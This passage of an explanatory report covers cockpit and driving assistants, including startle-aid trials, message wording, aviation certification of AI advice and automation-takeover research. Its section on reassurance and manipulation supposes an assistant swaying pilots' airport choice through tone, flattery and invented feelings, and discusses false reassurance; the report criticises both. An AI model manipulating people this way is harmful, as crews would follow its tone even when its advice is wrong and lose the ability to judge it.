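The lightning startled and surprised the pilots as intended, with average ratings of 7.0 out of 10 for startle and 7.6 for surprise. Pilots liked the attention cues best. One had missed a change in speed until a box highlighted it, and another said the boxes saved time even though they marked things the pilot was going to check anyway.

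Pilots had trouble paying attention to the breathing guide while flying. One became aware of it only during the last cycle, and others found it hard to think about their breathing while dealing with the failures. Nobody noticed the wristband during the exercise, though all had felt it in training. It might still have had an effect, but the trial didn't establish one. None of the pilots found the heart-rate display useful.

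The eye tracker also failed several times to register when pilots looked at the heading or their alignment with the runway. Red boxes stayed on these readings no matter how often the pilots checked them, and as more boxes appeared, pilots became unsure where to look first.

The pilots welcomed FOCUS overall but were unsure whether it reduced the harmful effects of startle. The trial couldn't show whether it did, because nobody flew the same emergencies without FOCUS.

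No controlled trial of FOCUS seems to have appeared since. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an EU progress report on the wider project, covers the period to February 2024 and mentions plans for another round of validation. The 2025 review *Digital assistant in Aviation*, by members of the FOCUS team, still cites only the results from the five pilots and lists automatic startle detection as future work. Sharma and colleagues' classifier could be a step towards automatic detection if it also works on pilots.

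### Matching guidance to workload and gaze

AdaptiveCoPilot adjusts its guidance to how busy the pilot's brain appears to be. Wen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface and gave a language model these measurements and data on what the pilot was doing. Rules based on a study of three expert pilots determined whether the model used pictures, sound or text, and how much information it gave.

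Eight licensed pilots then worked through preflight procedures in a virtual-reality cockpit under three conditions: AdaptiveCoPilot, a baseline version and randomly varied guidance. According to the summary in *Digital assistant in Aviation*, pilots using AdaptiveCoPilot finished sooner and spent more of their time in what the researchers considered the best range for working memory and perception.

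The comparison with random guidance helps separate the benefit of matching guidance to the pilot's state from the benefit of varying it. But the study used brain sensors on eight people doing a routine preflight check, with no sudden bang, falling speed or radio call to deal with, so it is weak evidence about helping a pilot during an engine failure.

A simpler system, the Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA), gives a spoken two-word prompt, such as "check speed", when a pilot neglects an instrument. It compares the pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots. In a trial with five professional pilots, the prompts drew their eyes to the right instruments. The prompts slightly increased workload and speed errors in the easier landings, but tended to help with heading and awareness in the harder ones.

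The review warns that FETA's voice could interfere with radio calls. It also describes a later system by Schwerd and Schulte that cut needless alerts by also checking the flight data. If the speed is steady and correct, there is little reason to interrupt a pilot for not looking at it.

### Calming drivers with voices and breathing guides

Experiments in driving simulators have tested help that addresses emotion more directly. In *Improving Automotive Safety by Pairing Driver Emotion and Car Voice Emotion* (2005), Nass, Jonsson and colleagues used five minutes of video clips to make 40 people happy or upset. The participants then drove for 20 minutes while the car made 36 remarks in either an energetic or a subdued voice. Drivers had fewer accidents and paid more attention to the road when the voice matched their mood (energetic for happy drivers, subdued for upset ones). Nass later said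 that drivers with a matching voice had less than half as many accidents as the others.

The results from drivers don't clearly support speaking softly to an upset pilot. The researchers knew each driver's mood because they had created it, whereas a cockpit system would have to guess the pilot's. Drivers also talked to the car more when its voice matched their mood, and a cockpit system shouldn't encourage conversation during an engine failure.

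Harris and Nass (2011), in *Emotion Regulation for Frustrating Driving Contexts*, tried changing how drivers interpreted annoying events. They divided 36 people into three groups, all of whom faced long red lights and drivers cutting in front of them. One group heard a voice play down each event, another heard it point out what the other road users had done wrong, and the third heard nothing. The first group drove better and reported less negative emotion than the other two.

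Reinterpretation suits a red light because feeling less annoyed does the driver little harm. But an engine failure is dangerous, so talking a pilot out of worrying about it could be a mistake.

Guided breathing also seems to have worked better in a car than it did in FOCUS. In *Just Breathe* (2018), Paredes, Zhou and colleagues had 24 people follow breathing guidance from a voice or from vibrations in the seat while driving a simulator. Both kinds of guidance slowed their breathing, the effect lasted after the guidance stopped, and driving safety didn't suffer. Nineteen of the 24 preferred the vibrations. The drivers had attention to spare on an ordinary drive, while the FOCUS pilots had just lost their autopilot.

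### What the assistant should do first

For the imagined airliner, these results suggest an order of action after the engine fails:

1. **Reduce demands.** The assistant holds back routine messages and shows only what the crew needs now. It does this after every serious warning, without trying to detect startle. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the engine failure slowed pilots' thinking even after allowing for startle and surprise, so a lighter workload may help pilots who aren't startled at all.
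2. **Point to the next vital task.** It marks one item at a time, starting with the flight path, then the urgent checklist steps. Flight data determine what to mark. If the assistant uses an eye tracker, its only job is to remove a mark early, and a mark also disappears when the reading returns to normal. A faulty tracker then can't fill the screen with red boxes.
3. **Use short, true sentences.** If a mark on the screen doesn't work and the problem is getting worse, the assistant speaks. It stays silent during radio calls unless the danger is immediate.
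4. **Offer breathing only when the aircraft is stable.** That could mean that speed, altitude and heading have stayed within limits for a minute, no urgent warning is active and the crew has secured the engine.

The last condition is strict because breathing takes time. On a normal approach, an airliner descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it loses about 350 feet during three ten-second breaths. In cruise, with the engine secured and 18 minutes to the nearest airport, the same half minute makes almost no difference. The breathing could come just before the pilots open the diversion page, when calming down would help them most.

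The offer of help should be a line on the screen that disappears by itself. It should include checking on the other pilot, the step that Reset Method users applied most often. A pulsing light is unnecessary, and filling the cockpit with green light after a failure would be awkward because green generally means that something is normal on Airbus displays.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. A fair trial would compare it with the simplified display alone, since the display may provide most of the benefit.

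### Good and bad wording

At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a five-word message takes two seconds and a 30-word one takes twelve. The messages below are invented.

| Situation | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is dropping | "You seem distracted. Have you considered checking your airspeed?" | "Speed low." |
| The crew sounds alarmed | "Don't panic. Everything is under control." | "Right engine failed. Left engine readings normal." |
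| A radio call has interrupted the checklist | "You forgot to finish the checklist." | "Engine checklist. Step four next." |
| Two speed readings disagree | "It's probably just a sensor." | "Speed readings disagree. Cause unknown." |
| The crew is choosing an airport | "Relax, there's plenty of time." | "Airport C closes in eighteen minutes." |
| The aircraft is stable | "Your stress level is high. Breathe now." | On the screen: "Aircraft stable. Take a breath. Check on each other." |

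The better messages give a fact or a next step and contain no comment on the pilot's feelings or competence. "Left engine readings normal" is safer than "the left engine is fine", because the assistant has only sensor readings to go on.

Developers should write and test these sentences in advance. A language model could write more personal ones, but even the frontier models did poorly on emotional intelligence in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. An improvised sentence could also include a false claim when the crew is least able to check it.

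### Reassurance, distraction and manipulation

False reassurance can be dangerous because a crew that hears "everything is under control" may stop looking for a second fault. A true statement such as "left engine readings normal" can also mislead if the assistant doesn't mention that fuel is leaking. The assistant should therefore withhold good news about one system while the crew still has to deal with an urgent warning about another.

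Some crews also need to feel more urgency. The crew of the 1978 Portland flight that ran out of fuel needed to know how many minutes of fuel were left, and a system that soothed them would have made the problem worse.

Any help can also distract the pilot, as FOCUS, FETA and COOL all did at times. A developer should measure how speed and altitude change in the half minute after each message, as well as whether pilots say they liked it.

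Emotional manipulation is harder to spot because it can improve test results. Suppose the assistant recommends Airport B in a warm, confident voice and describes Airport A in a worried one. More crews would probably choose B, and if B is usually right, the results would look better. But the pilots would be responding to the tone, and they would follow it just as readily when the assistant was wrong. Flattery ("a captain with your experience will see that B is best") and invented feelings ("I'm worried about landing at A") work the same way.

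The wristband raises a milder version of the problem. It imitates a calm heartbeat, which is meant to slow the pilot's own. That seems acceptable if the pilot knows what it does and can switch it off, as the FOCUS pilots could. Presenting the pulse as the pilot's real heart rate would be deceptive.

A workable rule is for the diversion assistant to use the same voice for every airport and sound urgent only for a reason it can state, such as a deadline or a falling speed. It shouldn't become more insistent because a pilot disagrees with its ranking. If the crew chooses airport A, it can repeat once that the runway leaves 200 metres to spare, then help them prepare to land there.

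## Showing that the advisor is safe enough to fly

An assistant with no link to the controls can still help cause a crash if it persuades both pilots to land on a runway that is too short. Before an airline can use it, the developer has to show a regulator that such errors will be rare enough. The usual method is a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways the system can fail, grade the effect of each, set a limit on how often it may happen, and decide what evidence would show that the system stays within the limit.

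### Grading the ways advice can fail

In certification, a failure condition is the effect of a fault on the aircraft and its occupants, graded by severity. For large aircraft, each grade has an assurance level, and the three most severe also have a limit on their average probability per flight hour.

| Grade | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No fixed number | D |
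| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work, perhaps some injuries | 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 hours) | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ (once in 10 million hours) | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (once in a billion hours) | A |

The probability limits suit equipment that breaks or wears out. A design mistake in software is there from the first flight, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate how likely it is. Regulators therefore use the assurance level to require more thorough development and checking the worse the possible effect of a mistake. A learned model gives some wrong answers even when nothing has broken and its developers have followed every step, so its error rate has to go into the probability calculation too.

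For the imagined assistant, the list might look like this:

| Failure | In the diversion | Effect | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The screen shows "No reliable advice" | The crew gathers the facts without help, as crews do today | Minor |
| Late | The table appears after Airport C's deadline | One option has gone and the crew has more to do | Minor or major |
| Wrong and obvious | The screen gives Airport B's runway as 30 metres long | Distraction, and less trust in the other figures | Minor |
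| Wrong but convincing | With a jammed flap, landing at Airport A takes 2,300 metres, but the screen still shows 1,900 | The crew may run off the end of a 2,100-metre runway | Hazardous, perhaps catastrophic |

The developer proposes the grades, and the regulator has to agree to them. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) similarly tells applicants to define and classify the failure conditions of any emergency landing system they want to add.

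### Calculating the rate of misleading advice

Convincing errors need the most attention. Their rate per flight hour depends on three numbers:

rate = *u* × *q* × *m*

Here *u* is how many times crews consult the assistant per flight hour, *q* is the chance that its advice is dangerously wrong, and *m* is the share of those errors that the pilots miss.

Suppose crews consult the assistant once in 100 flight hours, it is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 uses, and pilots miss one in ten of those errors. Pilots would then miss dangerous errors at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is ten times the rate allowed for a hazardous effect. If pilots miss three in four, the rate is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or 75 times the allowed rate.

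Both rates would be acceptable if running off the runway were graded as only major. If the regulator graded it as catastrophic, even the lower rate would be 1,000 times too high. The grade therefore matters more than the pilots' performance in this example, and a developer has an incentive to argue for a milder grade.

An hourly average can also make a poor system look good if crews seldom use it. Suppose they consult the assistant only after an engine failure, once in 100,000 flight hours. It could give dangerous advice in one emergency out of ten and still meet the limit for hazardous failures, if pilots missed only one error in ten. A regulator should therefore also ask for a limit per use.

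### How much credit to give the pilot

The figure for *m* is the hardest to defend. Certification guidance for large aircraft doesn't normally quantify human error. If a failure gives the crew a recognisable sign and the response isn't too demanding, analysts assume the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise, the designers have to change the system or the task.

Convincing advice gives no such sign. By that logic the pilots get no credit, so *m* is 1 and the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times the hazardous limit. This may be too harsh, since pilots catch some errors without an alarm. But the 737 MAX showed the danger of assuming that pilots will catch errors, because Boeing had counted on crews to recognise and stop an MCAS malfunction.

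In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests regulators ask whether the role a system gives its user is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Partial credit for crews catching the advisor's errors would need an experiment. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss no more than 10% of dangerous errors, a developer could give 29 crews bad advice in a simulated emergency, and all 29 would have to catch it. If one crew missed it, the developer would need 46 crews in total, and if two missed it, 61. Each crew can face the same bad advice only once, because a crew that has been fooled by it will look for it next time.

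The result would also apply only to the kind of error tested. Crews who notice a wrong runway length may still overlook missing traffic information. In the Hanover scenario, six of eight pilots overlooked it when they were given recommendations alone. The three in four used above comes from this result, but with eight pilots the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

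Flying the assistant without a failure can put an upper bound on its failure rate, but can't put its safety beyond doubt. If failures occur at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). That chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

For the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷, this means about 30 million flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to fly that many hours, and the developer couldn't change the software during that time. The catastrophic limit would take the same fleet 1,000 years.

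Counting uses instead of hours makes the task more manageable. If pilots miss one error in ten, the assistant meets the limit for hazardous failures when it is dangerously wrong less than once in 10,000 uses. Showing that takes about 30,000 test emergencies with no dangerous error, or 300,000 if pilots are assumed to catch no errors, and a computer can run that many.

It is hard to find 30,000 emergencies that are really different. AeroCopilotBench, the cockpit benchmark for language models, has 73. A developer could vary the weather and fuel in each one 400 times, but a model that wrongly closes the cowl flap during an engine fire would probably do so in most of the variations, and none of them would include a rare fault that nobody had thought of. Somebody also has to know the right answer to every test. If the developer uses another AI to write or mark the tests, then under EASA's principle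 that tool needs its own approval unless someone fully and independently verifies its output.

Code coverage, a standard measure of software testing, also doesn't work for neural networks. It measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, so that testers can make sure they try every branch. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a neural network to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage and prove almost nothing.

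### What independent checks and restricted use add

A developer can also design the system to reduce the rate. Suppose the rule-based checker described earlier stops 95% of dangerous drafts. The developer could also restrict the assistant to situations it handles well. Suppose 80% of its dangerous errors come from a few unusual cases, such as several failures at once or volcanic ash over half a region, and the assistant gives no advice in them.

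| Design | Pilots miss 1 in 10 | Pilots miss 3 in 4 | No credit for pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 75 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With the checker | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With the checker and restricted use | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With both measures, the assistant just meets the limit for hazardous failures, even if the pilots catch none of its errors. However, it gives no advice in the strangest emergencies, when a crew might want help most. Missing advice is a minor failure and leaves the crew no worse off than crews are today.

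Multiplying the numbers like this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous errors come from an out-of-date runway database that the checker also reads. The checker stops none of those, so even if it stops 95% of the others, it misses 14.5% overall. If pilots miss one in ten of the errors that reach them, the rate rises from 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.45 × 10⁻⁷, back above the limit. Pilots might also check less carefully if they know a program has already checked the advice. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) lists an agency position paper on when designers of flight-critical systems should use dissimilar designs to guard against shared faults.

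The checker also matters for certification. A hazardous failure condition calls for assurance level B, and Bezzecchi and his co-authors quote EASA as initially accepting no machine-learning parts at levels A or B. One way around this is to develop the checker and the landing-distance program conventionally at level B, so that a mistake by the model can't mislead the crew unless another part fails too. The model might then qualify for a lower level. EASA doesn't lower the level just because the model is part of a larger system, so the developer would have to demonstrate that the other parts are independent of the model.

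Airlines can use many tablet applications without certifying them as part of the aircraft, but this route is meant for software whose failure would have a minor effect at most. That is hard to claim for an assistant that could send a crew to the wrong runway. The FAA also has a special review for portable devices connected to aircraft systems. Tablets that only receive data are exempt from it, but that exemption concerns the connection, not whether the advice is right.

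### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They apply to data-driven systems, which learn from examples, and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

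In EASA's framework, AI assurance includes learning assurance and explainability. Learning assurance means showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on cases it hasn't seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what EASA's guidance asks for:

- The developer documents where the data came from and checks that they are accurate and cover the intended conditions.
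- Tests use separate data, including difficult and abnormal cases, and show how much a small change in the input affects the output.
- The developer shows that converting the model for the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse.
- Any later change to that computer or its software triggers a review of which evidence still holds.

The requirement to check the converted model would apply to a language model compressed to fit on board, so test results for the full-size version wouldn't be enough.

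Explainability is meant for two audiences. Engineers and investigators need to trace why the model gave an answer, which also requires recorded data. Pilots need an explanation they can use when they get the advice.

The human-factors part covers how people use the system. EASA's slides from November 2025 show that the agency has moved over-reliance from the ethics objectives to this part. That seems sensible, because a developer can measure over-reliance in a simulator and change the display to reduce it. The ethics part covers matters such as discrimination and the use of personal data, which would apply mainly if the assistant monitored its pilots.

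None of this is in force. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. AIN reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, developers of cockpit equipment have only the general framework.

EASA is also extending the guidance behind the rules to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It released a concept paper on these additions on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA says this is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap and that a consolidation phase will follow. EASA can already use its 2024 guidance to set special conditions for individual projects.

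### The FAA's approach and the industry standard

The FAA has started from individual products. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it plans to keep existing safety requirements wherever they work, begin with low-risk uses and learn from them. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs different safety methods. It does not cover ethics, but it counts bias as a safety problem when the bias affects performance, for example if a system that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than others.

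In its roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI as a person. It says AI "cannot be a copilot", because a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a human would. Responsibility for the AI's performance stays with the designer. This warning is a reason to be careful with assistants that talk, even if a voice is useful.

In practice, a company with an AI product for an airliner has to approach the FAA early. The FAA's 2026 list includes AI and machine learning as an emerging issue that may need an issue paper, which records how one applicant will show compliance.

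Collins Aerospace has been through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company chose this function because it only advises and is low-risk (level D). Collins described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how the network could meet the rules. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only one part of a larger program.

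Industry is working on a shared standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, calls ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE say developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. It also leaves out human factors and information security, which are covered in separate draft reports, so it doesn't address whether pilots notice a cockpit adviser's mistakes.

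According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on measuring the finished one, for example its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes. Ford, who describes the Collins project in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, similarly argues for verifying each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of the technology it uses. Testing the finished system works well for advice on cruising altitude, where a bad answer wastes fuel and tests can cover most of the possible inputs. It works less well for rare, dangerous errors, which tests may never reveal, so evidence about the development process is still useful.

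The FAA and EASA may become more aligned in their approaches. In June, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that their leaders would regularly review certification routes and flight-deck automation.

### No rule yet fits a language model

None of these rules or standards was written for language models. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning in general but leaves large language models for later editions. EASA's announcement of the 2026 draft mentions reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, but not language models. In September, EASA still listed them as an emerging technology on a conference programme.

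The existing requirements would also be hard to meet. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then usually refine them with reinforcement learning, which the first edition of the industry standard excludes. EUROCAE doesn't expect its analysis of that gap until June 2027. In its guidance, EASA also expects a record of how the developer produced each version, starting with the raw data. An avionics company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't provide one, because few developers publish their training data.

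The FAA's case-by-case route is open in principle. The most plausible application would use the language model for a task where an error would have a minor effect at worst, such as finding a page in the manual, and leave landing distances and checklist steps to conventional software.

Even simpler AI has had trouble reaching the cockpit. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation. The leading candidate was Daedalean's PilotEye camera system, which the FAA and EASA were reviewing together. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri that the company hoped for certification by the end of the year, apparently 2025. EASA's first approvals were due around the same time. Neither seems to have been announced by early December 2026. The Collins issue paper is an agreement on how to show compliance and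 doesn't certify the product.

The FAA says that ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system, uses risk models developed through machine learning. Whether that counts as machine learning in the cockpit depends on the definition, because engineers produced the models on the ground as fixed tables, which they can inspect and test more fully than a neural network.

### From the simulator to the airline

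If a regulator accepts the assistant's design, the remaining uncertainty is how crews will use it and what will happen in real weather, so the developer should release it in stages.

Simulator trials come first, comparing two-pilot crews that have the assistant with crews that don't. The comparison matters because unaided crews also choose bad airports. The scenarios should include some where the assistant gives convincing but wrong advice, gives no advice, or contradicts air traffic control, and the crews shouldn't know which they will get.

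The assistant can then run on real flights without showing the pilots anything. Once per flight, it works out a diversion for a hypothetical engine failure. A fleet of 50 airliners, each making 1,500 flights a year, would produce 75,000 cases a year in real weather. Many would be similar because airlines fly the same routes every day, but they would expose outdated runway data and broken weather feeds. A conventional program can check the arithmetic in all of them, and experienced dispatchers can judge a sample.

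After that, pilots could get the plain comparison table, and later the ranking. If each of the 50 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, crews will consult the assistant about 1,500 times a year. A first year without a dangerous error would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 500 uses. That limit is twice the rate of one in 1,000 assumed above, so it isn't a reason to drop the restrictions.

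The drafts that the checker stops are the most useful warning signs. If the model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 uses, the checker should stop one or two dangerous drafts a year across this fleet. Ten would mean that the model is much worse than the tests suggested, even if no crew saw the bad advice. If a crew follows dangerous advice, the assistant should be withdrawn at once. With the checker in place and pilots missing one error in ten, the chance of this happening in the fleet's first year is less than 1%, so a mistaken estimate would be a more likely explanation than bad luck.

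EASA suggests asking how the developer will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data, cyber threats and misuse once the system is released. NASA's software handbook recommends measuring how often people override an AI system. A falling override rate could mean that the advice has improved or that pilots have stopped checking it. The airline can find out which by including convincing errors in the advice during pilots' regular simulator sessions and comparing the share that pilots miss with the figure in the safety assessment.

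## Sharing control: monitoring, takeover and loss of skill

A pilot who stops checking the assistant's advice still has to fly the aircraft, but someone who only supervises a machine's flying or driving has much less reason to pay attention. Nothing may go wrong for months, and then the supervisor has seconds to resume control from the automation, either on request or on their own initiative. This is called a takeover. Airline crews have worked this way for decades, and millions of drivers now do too.

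### Leaving people the hardest moments

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem, mainly in industrial plants. Designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to include the rare and difficult cases. Because the machine does the easy parts of the job, people also lose the practice that prepared them for the hard ones.

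Manual skills fade without use, especially timing corrections and judging their size. A former expert who takes over may overcorrect and make the process swing, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own inputs are causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often.

Someone who hasn't been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date understanding of it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that and needs more skill than usual.

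Watching the machine is difficult as well. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also contradictory to ask the operator to check those decisions, since the operator is poorly placed to judge them.

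Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because people have to step in least often. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, which depend on people's ability to adapt but often treat differences in how people work as a fault to remove.

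Pilots' skills at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand seem to last better than their mental skills. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The first two skills were mostly intact, even if the pilots rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. These tasks are closer to what a diversion assistant would take over.

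A system that only advises might also weaken skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. But the result fits Bainbridge's warning that people who follow advice get no practice working things out for themselves.

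### Better in normal use, worse after a failure

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve normal operation and make failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, where a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 the group pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

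Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
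| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

The results for workload were the least consistent. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, two found that it raised it, and four found no difference.

The trade-off looked steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although that figure seems to come from only two experiments. The imagined assistant takes the same step when it ranks Airport B first, even though it isn't connected to the controls.

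Most of the participants were students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The operators ran a procedure by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support didn't make them significantly worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness scores went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the tree comparison "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. They had argued earlier that such systems are too unpredictable for designers to deduce people's performance from general experimental results.

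Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation fails, because the valve had failed but the support software hadn't. The experiment also had only eight crews per condition and didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

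Both results could be correct, because software that helps people deal with a broken valve stops being useful when the software itself fails. According to NASA, making the automation's state and reasoning visible can reduce the problems after a failure, but the 2014 analysis was too small to confirm this.

### Air France 447 and a sudden return of control

Air France 447 was cruising over the Atlantic when its autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, gives the sequence of events to the second.

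| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The speed readings fail, probably because of ice crystals. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying increases thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
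| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The aircraft was flying normally when the copilots took over, but they never started the procedure for unreliable speed readings or mentioned the stall warning. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast.

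The stall warning was misleading too. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Guidance on the screen probably made matters worse. The flight director, whose bars show a pilot where to steer, disappeared when the speed readings failed and later reappeared. At one point the bars indicated a climb, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. Under the procedure for unreliable speed, crews are supposed to switch the flight director off.

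The crash closely fits Bainbridge's description of a takeover, but it doesn't show that these pilots had lost a skill, because they may never have had enough practice to acquire it. The BEA noted that the safety of the design depended on pilots recognising an approaching stall, which they were unlikely to encounter more than a few times in a career.

In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Five minutes of manual flying during each take-off and landing would total less than three hours, none of it at cruising altitude.

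### SAE Level 2 cars, where the driver must keep watching

Unlike an airline pilot, a driver supervising an SAE Level 2 car's steering and speed usually has no trained colleague, no simulator sessions and very little time to react.

Automatic emergency braking clearly prevents crashes, but the evidence for partial automation (SAE Level 2) is much weaker. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond the effect of emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features.

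Manufacturers' safety comparisons can be misleading. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. A common problem is that people use these systems more on some roads than on others. Suppose drivers crash once per million kilometres in town and once per four million on motorways, and drive equally far on each. Their overall rate is 0.625 crashes per million kilometres. A system used only on motorways would have a rate of 0.25 and look 2.5 times as safe, even if it prevented no crashes.

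Research on drivers' attention is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that in some studies drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. Some studies also found an unhelpful change in mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

A more reliable system gives the driver even less to do. If a driver has to take over once every 10,000 kilometres, then at 120 km/h they watch for an average of 83 hours between takeovers. If the manufacturer makes the system ten times as reliable, that rises to 833 hours. Some of the safety benefit can be lost if drivers become more likely to miss a takeover, but the improved car is still safer overall unless they become ten times as likely to miss one.

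Tesla's systems have received the most official attention. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or reduce the impact. Tesla had already recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to prevent misuse. Nearly 99% had the software fix by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, partly because cars with the fix were still crashing.

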